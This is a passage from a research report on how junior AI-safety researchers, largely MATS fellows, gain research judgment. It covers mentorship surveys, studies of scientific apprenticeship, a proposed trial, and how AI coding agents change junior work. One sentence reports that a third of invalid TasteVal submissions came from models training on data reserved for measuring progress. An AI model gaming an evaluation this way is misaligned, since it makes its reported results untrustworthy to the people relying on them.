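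A second mentor is the most direct check on a blind spot. The ratings in *TASTE* suggest that a second opinion will often differ from the first, though much of that disagreement may be noise. But a fellow who gets opposite answers from two experienced people and can explain why each believes what they do has learned more than by predicting either answer correctly. Co-mentors and group meetings make second opinions easier to get, as do the opening weeks, when fellows hear about several agendas.

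### Learning without a mentor

Some career guides tell newcomers that they don't need a mentor, because they can get almost everything a mentor provides by doing research, discussing it with peers and getting their feedback, although it will take a bit longer and they'll hit a few more dead ends. In a survey from winter 2023–24, 38% of MATS fellows considered mentorship the most valuable part of the program. Most named something else, which gives the guides' view some support.

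How much longer it takes to learn without a mentor probably depends on the decision. Peers can spot a missing control, but they are less help in judging whether a question deserves three months of work, because they haven't seen many such projects end either. "A few more dead ends" of that length could take most of a year. A mentor who watches someone work can also point out a skill that neither the learner nor their peers knew was missing. Nobody has measured the difference between learning with and without a mentor, and it matters a great deal because most people who want a mentor in alignment can't get one.

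In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo writes that people occasionally start doing great work without any mentorship, and advises anyone who wants to try this to choose research with fast feedback loops. An interpretability project on a small model is a better choice for them than a new theory of agency.

Newcomers can also ask a researcher for a single conversation instead of mentorship. Well-known researchers get more requests than they can answer, but a recent paper's first author, who is often only a few years ahead, may be glad to spend half an hour discussing it. The newcomer can write down three ideas for building on the paper, rate each one beforehand, and then ask the researcher to rate the ideas too.

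## Whether supervised researchers gain better judgment

Fellows at MATS generally say their judgment improved during the program. Nobody has compared them with similar people who spent the same months reading or working without a mentor, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from supervision. Studies of scientists have better comparison groups, and they suggest that the people a newcomer trains with can greatly affect the newcomer's career. But nearly all of them measure publications, jobs and prizes, which depend on much more than judgment.

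### How much fellows think they improved

The most direct figure comes from winter 2023–24, when 63 fellows did research under mentors for about ten weeks. At the start and end, MATS asked them how well they could choose and change a research direction on their own, using this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs significant guidance on research direction |
| 3 | Often unsure when to stop and try something else |
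| 5 | Can tell when they are stuck, but not necessarily what would work better |
| 8 | Can usually find and pursue fruitful directions independently |
| 10 | Could lead a research team |

The average rating rose by 1.35 points. For someone who started at 5, that is a little less than halfway to 8, which would be good progress for ten weeks if the ratings were accurate. Fellows reported larger gains in technical skill (1.53 points) and in their knowledge of other groups' research agendas (1.93). Judgment may be slower to improve, though a point on one scale may not represent the same amount of improvement as a point on another.

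Self-ratings can overstate or understate how much fellows improved. Fellows who have just spent a winter on a project have a motive to believe they learned from it, and those whose project went well may take credit for decisions their mentor made. But fellows who have watched a senior researcher choose experiments may realise that their first rating was too high. MATS suggests this as one reason some fellows' ratings of their own skill or knowledge fell. Suppose a fellow gives themselves a 6 in the first week, when an accurate rating would have been 4, and an accurate 6 in the last week. They have improved by two points, but the survey shows no change.

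Mentors also rated their fellows, but only once, halfway through. The average rating for research judgment was 7.2, and without an earlier rating, we can't tell whether anyone had improved.

In the previous summer's survey, reported in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, fellows directly rated how much they had improved at changing research direction independently. The rating was 7.0, where 10 meant "significant improvement". It can't be compared with the 1.35 points because it measures how large the change felt. Seventeen of the 60 fellows also answered an optional question about what they would have done without the program. All 17 said they would have spent the summer less usefully, eight of them much less usefully. Fellows who regretted coming were probably less likely to respond.

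### Mentors, peers and discussion groups

Among the winter fellows, 38% considered mentorship the most valuable part of the program, and half of the others chose their peers. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from the first four programs, 72% considered mentorship the most valuable part or a significant part of what they gained, and 82% said the same of their peers.

Peers may deserve some of this credit, but they were also being mentored. A fellow who hears over lunch why another fellow's mentor rejected an experiment is learning from that mentor secondhand, so the same peers might be less useful in a program without mentors.

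Mentors also varied in how much they helped. One winter fellow wrote that their own choice of research directions would have been far less valuable than their mentor's advice. Another met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end and mostly gave updates. According to MATS, the mentors who added least generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. An average for all mentored fellows therefore combines people who got a lot of supervision with people who got hardly any.

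Fellows thought less of the program's discussion groups. In winter 2023–24, the program held seven weekly sessions, each with a reading list, on questions such as how hard alignment is and how to prioritise safety research. The median fellow attended four and considered the groups a small part of the program's value. Fifty-one percent would have preferred fewer sessions, and another 6% many fewer. Attendance had been worse the summer before. Rocket and colleagues report that about a quarter of fellows attended none of the four sessions of an alignment course and only about 15% attended all of them, probably because many mentors had set their own reading and some had told fellows to give the course low priority.

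These groups were a poor test of reading, so they don't show that supervised research teaches more. They discussed AI strategy, and there is no sign that they involved active reading. They also took time from the projects that fellows had come to do. One fellow complained that a session and its reading took about half a day as deadlines approached. It also isn't surprising that people get less from a few hours a week than from their full-time work.

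### What alumni say later

Judgment about research questions takes a long time to show, so surveys of alumni could in principle reveal more than a survey in a programme's last week. The 2024 survey got replies from 72 people, 46% of alumni, and 78% of them were doing alignment research, either at an organisation or independently. The true share would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, and 90% if all of them were. People who had left the field were probably less likely to reply.

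Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or after the program, most often on the LessWrong forum. MATS reports that for 78%, the publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, but only 8% said the program had made it much better. The question about quality is more relevant to judgment, but it is an odd one to answer about a publication that wouldn't have existed without the program.

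Career outcomes were less encouraging in a follow-up of the 2024 extension phase. MATS heard from 18 fellows about five months after the extension ended. About 61% were working full-time on AI safety, and three of the 18 had no job. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier AI company and had done so. These outcomes are weak evidence of the fellows' judgment, because there were far more applicants than jobs and some fellows had visa problems.

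In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. The analysis covers 106 respondents, who gave these answers:

| Benefit | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

Alumni named skill more often than any other item on the list, but it leads by only two people, and less than a third of respondents named it. According to the analysis, connections and résumés dominate the list and alumni named skill less often. That is true only if we add résumés, connections and references together, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skill, and some of those 75 may come from the same people. The skill category also combines research skill with technical skill, so an alumnus who mainly learned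 to train models would count the same as one who learned which experiments were worth running.

These alumni chose to answer, and those who felt they had gained most may have been the most likely to respond. They had also passed a strict admissions process. In winter 2023–24, the program accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Of those fellows, 24% said they would otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one, so some of their improvement would have happened anyway.

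### Mentor ratings and research plans

The analysis of MATS's selection data that cast doubt on coding tests also contains more detail on individual fellows. It is unsigned, dated May 10, 2026, and consists of 31 short studies meant to help MATS redesign its admissions. Its tables are more useful than its written conclusions, which don't always match them.

Mentors in the program rate fellows on four things: skill in their field, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the program's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* looks for the single weighted average that accounts for as much of the variation in these ratings as possible. If the four were unrelated, it would account for about 25%. If they always rose and fell together, it would account for 100%. When every pair of ratings has the same correlation *r*, the share is

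share = (1 + 3*r*) / 4

In four cohorts, the actual share was between 60% and 69%, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6. So mentors who rate someone's research highly also tend to rate their commitment highly. MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that a good general impression raises every rating, but good fellows may also just be good at several things. Either way, the ratings are poorly suited to detecting a change in judgment alone, and none of the four ratings measures judgment directly.

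In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application features such as education, coding scores and reviewers' assessments explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in these ratings in three cohorts. The written summary puts the limit at about 25%, but two of the three figures exceed that. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, so some of the apparent fit is probably luck.

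The unexplained variation includes the effects of teaching, but also ability that an application doesn't reveal, luck with the project, and differences between mentors, so it doesn't show that most of what makes a good fellow comes from the program. If a strict mentor gives a 6 to work that a generous one would give an 8, no application form could have predicted the difference. As with the coding test, looking only at admitted fellows also makes applications seem less informative than they are.

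The written research plan that fellows submit partway through the program seems more likely to show their judgment. In winter 2023–24, fellows had to explain the risk that motivated their work, how the research would reduce that risk, and what they would do next. But reviewers' grades for these plans have hardly agreed with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between a fellow's grade and whether they later published anything was between −0.03 and 0.08.

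The plans and the ratings may measure different abilities, or one of them may be mostly noise. Either way, a researcher using existing records to test whether supervision improves judgment would first have to decide which measure to believe, and that choice could easily change the answer.

### Building a laser from papers

Scientists have trained newcomers by apprenticeship for much longer, and sociologists and economists have studied the results. In *The TEA Set*, one of the best-known studies, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) examined whether laboratories could learn a new technique from papers alone. Collins, who was not involved in the work on cognitive apprenticeship, describes how British laboratories tried to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that Canadian researchers had recently announced.

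Collins interviewed the scientists and found that none had built a working laser using only written instructions. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one working. Talking to someone who had only read about the laser, or had tried and failed to build one, was not enough. The builders didn't always know which details of their own design mattered, so they couldn't have put them all in a paper.

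This is good evidence that experienced researchers know things they haven't written down, but it came from a handful of laboratories, and those with the right contacts may also have had more money or skill. Some scientists held information back from competitors, so a more open paper might have helped. Building the laser was also like replicating an experiment, which is easier than a newcomer's task of choosing a research question, because the laboratories knew what they wanted to build and could see whether it worked. AI researchers can now share their code, which would solve part of the problem, but code doesn't show why they thought an experiment was worth running.

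### Students whose professors were expelled

A much larger study used the Nazi dismissal of professors to separate the effect of good professors from the effect of good students. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Over the next two years about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts. They had produced nearly half of the field's output, measured by publications weighted by citations. The University of Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while some departments lost none.

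*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) compares the outcomes of 690 students who completed doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. Such a comparison would normally be misleading, because the best students go to the best departments and would have done well elsewhere. But the Nazi government didn't choose which professors to expel based on how promising their students were.

Waldinger scored professors by how often other mathematicians had cited their work from 1925 to 1932, and measured each department's quality by its professors' average score. A department whose professors scored 1, 2 and 3 had an average of 2, which fell to 1.5 if it lost the professor who scored 3. Waldinger then compared how students' outcomes changed in departments with and without such losses.

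As an invented example, suppose the share of students publishing their dissertation in a top journal fell from 40% to 25% in the departments that lost their best professors, and from 20% to 18% in the others. The two-point fall is roughly what would have happened anyway, perhaps because of policies that affected every university. The remaining 13 points are the estimated effect of the losses. The first group's higher starting share doesn't matter, because the method compares changes.

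The real estimates are large. They show the effect of an increase of one standard deviation in the quality of the faculty:

| Outcome | Average student | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

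The main weakness for our purposes is that a department provides much more than supervision. Students who lost their professors also lost lectures, recommendation letters and introductions to other mathematicians, and some must have lost an adviser halfway through a dissertation. This upheaval could have harmed their careers even if the remaining professors were equally good teachers. Some departments, such as the one at Aachen's technical university, lost professors but had a higher average faculty quality afterward, which helps separate the effect of losing good professors from the effect of losing professors in general.

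Strong students may also have avoided the damaged departments after 1933, which would make the losses look more harmful than they were. Waldinger found that leaving out Jewish students, many of whom emigrated, didn't change the results. But the data include only people who finished a doctorate, so they omit anyone who gave up.

There is some evidence that the supervisor mattered as well as the department. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the careers that suffered most were those of students whose own supervisors had been highly cited. The quality of a department's professors mattered a great deal for doctoral students, but Waldinger's companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that it had no effect on how productive their established colleagues were. This fits the idea that newcomers learn from the people around them and experts no longer need to.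 However, the paper attributes the difference to students not yet having a professional network outside their university, so contacts may have mattered as much as teaching.

These results probably apply more to a doctorate than to a fellowship. The mathematicians typically spent about three years on a dissertation after four or five years of courses, while a MATS fellow's main program lasts about three months.

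### Students of future prizewinners

Without an event like the expulsions, researchers have to find students who were alike to begin with. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) looked at 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It matched mentors who seemed equally good at the time into groups of six, using 11 attributes including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize.

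The idea is that the future prizewinner already had some unusual skill, but students couldn't see it when they chose a mentor. The six mentors' students should therefore have been equally able on average. If the prizewinner's students did better, it was presumably because of something they learned.

Students who graduated before their mentor won a prize were 5.2 times as likely as other mentors' students to win a prize themselves, and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. When the researchers compared students within matched groups and adjusted for other differences, the figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4. But they adjusted for some things that a good mentor can improve, such as how often other scientists cite the student's work, so they may have removed part of the real effect along with the bias.

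Ma and colleagues also checked whether the two groups of students were alike. Both groups got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and their IQs did not differ significantly in a sample with IQ data. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records than the others, with 28 citations a year compared with 37, but they later overtook them. This makes it less likely that the prizewinners' students were simply more talented from the start, and it would make sense if they had learned to choose questions that take longer to produce results.

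Still, a visitor to a laboratory may quickly notice a mentor's skill that doesn't appear in citation counts, and students with good judgment might have chosen those mentors for that reason. Prizewinners can also help former students win prizes by nominating them or making their work better known. The results were similar for students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. Those students can't have chosen the mentor because of the prize, but the mentor could still have nominated them after winning it.

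Ma and colleagues found that students were more likely to win prizes if they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with that mentor. This bears on the worry that apprentices copy their mentor's blind spots. Ma and colleagues suggest that mentors pass on skills that apply to new topics, such as choosing problems and framing questions. However, they didn't measure those skills, and very able students may simply become independent sooner. The result is at least a reason not to treat it as a failure when a fellow leaves a mentor's agenda after a year.

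### Learning from the rest of the group

Prizes and professorships come decades later and depend on many things. Feldon and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring judgment in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of PhD Students' Skill Development*. They followed 336 American doctoral students in the life sciences and scored the students' research skills from their writing as they progressed.

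The laboratory head's involvement in lab work and mentoring didn't significantly predict whether students' skills improved. But junior students were more than four times as likely to be improving when postdocs and senior students actively participated in laboratory discussions. The head may be busy or may not remember well what beginners find difficult, while a postdoc made the same mistakes a few years ago and is often in the room.

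This was an observational study, so the laboratories with lively discussions may also have had better students or more money. Professors may have encouraged those discussions by hiring postdocs who like to teach. A nonsignificant result for professors also doesn't mean they had no effect, especially if nearly all of them did at least the minimum. Even so, the study is more relevant here than a study of prizes, because Feldon and colleagues scored what students could do.

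Other studies also suggest that a newcomer needs more than one adviser:

- Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that the people who mentored them as postdocs mattered more to their success than those who had mentored them as graduate students.
- In Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, which covers more than 95,000 scientists, people who had had several doctoral supervisors went on to train more doctoral students than people who had had one. Having supervisors with very different expertise made it more likely that they would train many students, but also that they would train none.
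- Among holders of early-career awards from the US National Institutes of Health, Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, found that research mentors were associated with publications and grants, while help with careers and morale more often came from others.

All three findings could partly reflect selection, since stronger researchers find it easier to attract several mentors and get good postdoctoral positions. But together with the high ratings that MATS alumni give their peers, they are a reason to doubt that newcomers learn mostly from the weekly meeting with a senior mentor. If Feldon and colleagues are right, a newcomer who sits next to a moderately experienced colleague may learn more than one who has a famous mentor but nobody to ask between meetings.

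### Co-authors are not always mentors

AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan (2019), in *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations*, identified 2.5 million pairs of mentors and protégés from lists of authors. They treated scientists as junior for the first seven years after their first paper and as senior after that. If a junior and a senior scientist in the same field, both in the US, wrote a paper together, the senior one counted as a mentor. This measures coauthorship rather than mentorship, and the size of the dataset doesn't correct for that.

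Under this rule, someone in their eighth year counts as the mentor of a friend in their seventh, while a supervisor who gives two years of advice without putting their name on a paper doesn't count as a mentor. The preprint reports that having more highly cited mentors raised the later impact of protégés by up to 36%, and that women who stayed in science gained more from male mentors. *Nature Communications* published a version in November 2020. The researchers retracted it the next month, after independent experts agreed with critics that co-authorship isn't a valid measure of mentorship.

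Anyone studying alignment fellowships could make a similar mistake by counting fellows' citations or accepted papers, because mentors are often co-authors.

### A trial for alignment

Ma and colleagues say that researchers can't assign students to mentors at random because it might harm the students' careers. That objection is weaker for a fellowship that already turns away people it would like to accept. MATS reports that in summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied, around 120 received offers, and around 63 more were waitlisted. Each mentor could name more acceptable applicants than they have room for, and a lottery could decide who gets the places.

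The people who lost the lottery would need the same pay, computing budget, office and access to peers as the fellows, or the trial would measure the effects of those things along with the effect of supervision. They would do research too, but read actively during the hours that fellows spend with a mentor. Some of them would find a mentor anyway, as 13% of the winter 2023–24 fellows expected to, which would make the measured difference somewhat too small.

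The trial wouldn't have to be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations with the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people. For a difference of half a standard deviation, that is 64 in each group, which is about the size of one MATS cohort in total. A difference of 0.3 would take about 178 in each group. Testing everyone at the start as well would reduce these numbers, because some of the final differences between people would already be present in the first test.

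Everyone would then work alone on an unfamiliar problem, and graders who didn't know who had been mentored would assess the work. This is like measuring the call-centre agents' sales after their paired meetings had ended. An AI agent could write everybody's code, as in *TasteVal*.

MATS's research-taste test could be a second measure. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts. If we treat them as two halves of one test, the reliability of the whole is (2 × 0.64) / (1 + 0.64), or about 0.78, which is good enough for comparing groups. But MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took it for misusing AI, and their average score was as high as the top band's, so participants would have to take it under supervision. It's also unclear whether people who do well on the test later do better research.

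Skill at choosing questions would take longer to assess. A year later, each participant could propose three projects they would spend months on, and several experienced researchers could rate the proposals without seeing the names. The organisers should pay people in both groups to come back for this, including those who have left the field. Otherwise the trial would have the same gap as the alumni surveys.

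## How AI agents change junior work and mentoring

Newcomers have often made up for some of the effort of training them by doing work that their team needed. A senior colleague would give them a short task with clear instructions and an easily checked result, such as rerunning an evaluation on a new model. The newcomer was slow and made mistakes, but the colleague still saved time. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision, are best at the same kind of task.

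### Tasks that agents can take over

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company announced that it had an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

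| Task | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that serves models to users | | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

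Whether a senior researcher still saves time by giving a task to a newcomer depends on how often an agent would fail at it. Suppose a task would take the researcher three hours, and a newcomer could do it with one hour of the researcher's help. An agent needs 20 minutes of the researcher's time for instructions and checking, plus another 90 minutes whenever it fails. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost in minutes is

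cost = 20 + 90(1 − *p*)

At March's success rate of 23%, using the agent takes 89 minutes, and the newcomer is the better choice. At 46% it takes 69 minutes, and at 79% it takes 39. The agent takes less time than the newcomer once it succeeds about 56% of the time. These times are made up, but routine work such as watching training runs will probably be the first that no longer offsets the time spent training newcomers.

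*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes something similar in surgery. Surgical robots gave the expert at the console control of the procedure, so surgeons needed trainees less, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. This can happen without anyone deciding to train fewer people.

Agents can also do much of the work in a replication. SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI 'teammate' just outperformed Anthropic* (2026) reports that a startup's agent beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating scientific papers on its own. The evidence is weak because it comes from AI-written summaries of a news story, and a ranking doesn't show how often any of the agents succeeded. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) gives clearer figures for improving code that already works, reporting that Opus 5.5, given up to 12 hours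 per task, did better than experts' programs on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. A newcomer who has an agent replicate a paper may get a matching result without having to find any bugs, and finding bugs is much of what a replication teaches.

These figures will soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

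### Fewer questions for senior colleagues

To study how its own staff worked with its model Claude, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. In the interviews, staff said they first asked Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. Another depended on their team 80% less than before, but considered the remaining 20% crucial. About half reported no change in how they worked with their team.

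One senior engineer was sad to get fewer questions from junior people, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. That may well be right for questions about how a tool works, since an agent answers immediately and nobody has to feel embarrassed about asking.

A colleague can notice a problem that the newcomer didn't ask about. Suppose a newcomer's training run keeps crashing because the dataset is too large for the chip's memory. An agent can fix the crash in a few minutes. A senior researcher might ask why the experiment needs such a large dataset, and find out that a smaller one would answer the question in an hour. The newcomer gets the run working either way, but only the conversation improves their choice of experiment.

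OpenAI reports a similar change. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels.

The Anthropic study can't show how much mentoring people lost. The *Claude at Work Survey* has no questions about mentoring or colleagues, so the evidence on mentoring comes from interviews with the first 53 people who responded. Staff also gave their names, which may have made them kinder about the company's product. The study dates from August 2025, when more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. Agents have improved much since then, so newcomers may now ask their colleagues even less.

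Mentors can replace some of the lost conversations. For example, a newcomer could come to each meeting with the five most important questions they asked an agent that week, along with its answers. The mentor can read them in a few minutes and look for signs that the newcomer has misunderstood something or is working on the wrong problem.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

Some Anthropic staff worried about learning less themselves. One engineer said that debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading a lot of code that turns out not to matter, which gives people a better understanding of the whole system, whereas with Claude they go straight to the problem.

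Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this worry with a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. According to InfoQ (2026), they recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year. Everyone did two coding tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them, and half had an AI assistant for the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz.

*AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026), one programmer's notes on the experiment, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as news reports often say. Engineer's Codex, which covers software engineering, gives the effect as 0.74 standard deviations. That would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the people who coded by hand. The AI users took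 about 19.5 minutes and the others 23, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, this is likely because people without AI ran into many more errors specific to Trio and had to work out what caused them.

AI users who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But they chose how to use it, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or more experienced to begin with. Yao describes a randomised experiment in school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which suggests that the type of help matters. An ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on an exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave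 hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades.

A quiz on a programming library tests little of the judgment that research requires. A three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026) is a little more relevant, because drafting a patent takes professional judgment. Yao reports that AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group, but juniors on average did not. The juniors' scores were more often either poor or good, so AI may have sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

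Yao's own study also suggests that the effect depends on the person. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, but looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT came out, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the association was smaller and could have been due to chance. In one of those contests, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards these signs were on higher-scoring teams.

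This may be a selection effect, since people who let AI do their practice are unlikely to qualify for a contest without it. Alignment fellowships are also selective, but they usually let applicants use AI, so they may admit some people whose good work samples reflect the agent's skill more than their own.

People may also find it hard to limit their use of AI when it's cheap. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Some of them probably asked because they were already struggling.

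None of these experiments tested whether people got better at choosing a question or an experiment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that company usage data mostly show people using skills they already have, and reveal little about whether they are gaining new ones. The experiments still matter for research, because a newcomer who can't debug code will also find it hard to catch an agent's mistakes.

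### More experiments in a month

Losing practice at coding may be worth it if newcomers get more practice at research. Nanda noticed that his MATS fellows became strikingly better within about six months, and he thinks better language models explain a good part of this. He considers coding one of the areas where these models are most obviously useful. But it's hard to tell from finished projects how much of the improvement was in the fellows' own judgment and how much was in the amount they could get done.

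Suppose each experiment takes four hours to code, three hours to run and one hour to think about. A newcomer can do 20 of them in a month of 20 eight-hour days. If an agent cuts the coding to half an hour, each experiment takes four and a half hours, and the newcomer can do about 35. The newcomer then gets about 15 more chances a month to choose an experiment and see whether it was a good choice. OpenAI's researchers seem to be running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although OpenAI also had much more computing power by then.

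The gain depends on keeping the hour of thinking. A newcomer who lets the agent interpret each result and suggest the next step could run even more experiments while making hardly any decisions.

More training runs don't always lead to better results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 write its own code as well as choose the experiments. It did roughly three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was no more efficient overall.

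The human experts in *TasteVal* had an agent to write their code but weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A mentor could set the same rule for a newcomer, who would be able to run more experiments and still make all the research decisions.

### Feedback from a model

*TasteVal* suggests that the best models are good at choosing experiments, so they could also comment on a newcomer's choices. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task, though the figure is uncertain because there were only eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a newcomer could afford to consult a model about every experiment instead of waiting for a weekly meeting.

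But in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, models seemed only about half as efficient when they couldn't see their scores, so a newcomer should trust a model's advice less on a project with no clear measure of success.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this isn't evidence that people were more inventive. Combining and adjusting known methods was enough to do well, and most newcomers will also do that in their first year.

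Models are worse at judging which questions deserve an answer. Baig and colleagues gave models the 92 pairs of safety research proposals on which researchers mostly agreed. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance. One reason may be that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it started from. When the two proposals in a pair answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, and newer models may do better.

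Political science shows a similar split. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a tiny share of what agents write, and people set the research priorities.

A newcomer should probably ask a model about the next experiment and ask a mentor whether the project is worth doing. This would also use the mentor's time better, because meetings could go towards discussing which question to study instead of explaining control groups.

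Newcomers learn more from a model, as from a mentor, if they write down their own answer before asking. When they disagree with the model about which of two quick experiments to run, they can run both and see which is more informative. This protects them from copying the model's blind spots, which could spread much further than a mentor's because thousands of people use the same model.

Nobody seems to have tested whether feedback from a model improves people's research judgment. People interviewed by MATS think senior researchers use agents better than juniors, so newcomers may already need some judgment to get good advice from a model.

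### Starter projects with agents

Mentors can assume that an agent will write the code for a starter project. The project should therefore ask the newcomer to predict results, check the agent's work, and decide what to run, since these are still useful for a newcomer to do.

Predictions are easy to score. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments, and their measure would work just as well for people:

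error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores

Suppose a newcomer's first four experiments scored 60, 64, 62 and 68, an average change of 4 points. If the newcomer predicts 71 for the next experiment and it scores 70, the prediction is off by 1 point, which is an error of 0.25 when divided by the average change. Predicting no change from 68 would have given an error of 0.5. In Jaffe and Sherburn's data, always predicting no change gave an average error of 0.61, and even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.21 because of random variation. The best models had closed about half of the gap between those two figures. A newcomer who can't predict better than "no change" after 20 experiments doesn't yet understand what affects the score.

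Writing down predictions may also lead to better experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often recorded numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run. The model became 1.38 times as efficient, though this could be luck, and it also searched the literature more widely.

To give a newcomer practice at checking an agent's work, a mentor can prepare five short analyses, plant a mistake in two of them, and ask which results the newcomer would trust. The mentor knows the answer, so they can give feedback immediately. Realistic mistakes to plant are easy to find. In *TasteVal*, for example, a third of the invalid submissions came from models training on data that they were supposed to use only for measuring progress.

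Suppose a newcomer's small project is to test whether a model agrees with false claims more often when the user says they are an expert. The newcomer predicts a rise of 5 percentage points. Within an hour, an agent writes 200 questions in two versions, runs them, and has another model grade the answers. The agent reports that agreement rose from 18% to 31%, an increase that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

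The result is much larger than predicted, so the newcomer reads 40 of the answers that the grader marked as agreement. In 15 of them, the model begins with a polite remark, such as "You clearly know this field", and then corrects the claim. The newcomer rewrites the grading instructions and has the agent grade everything again. The figures are now 14% and 17%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

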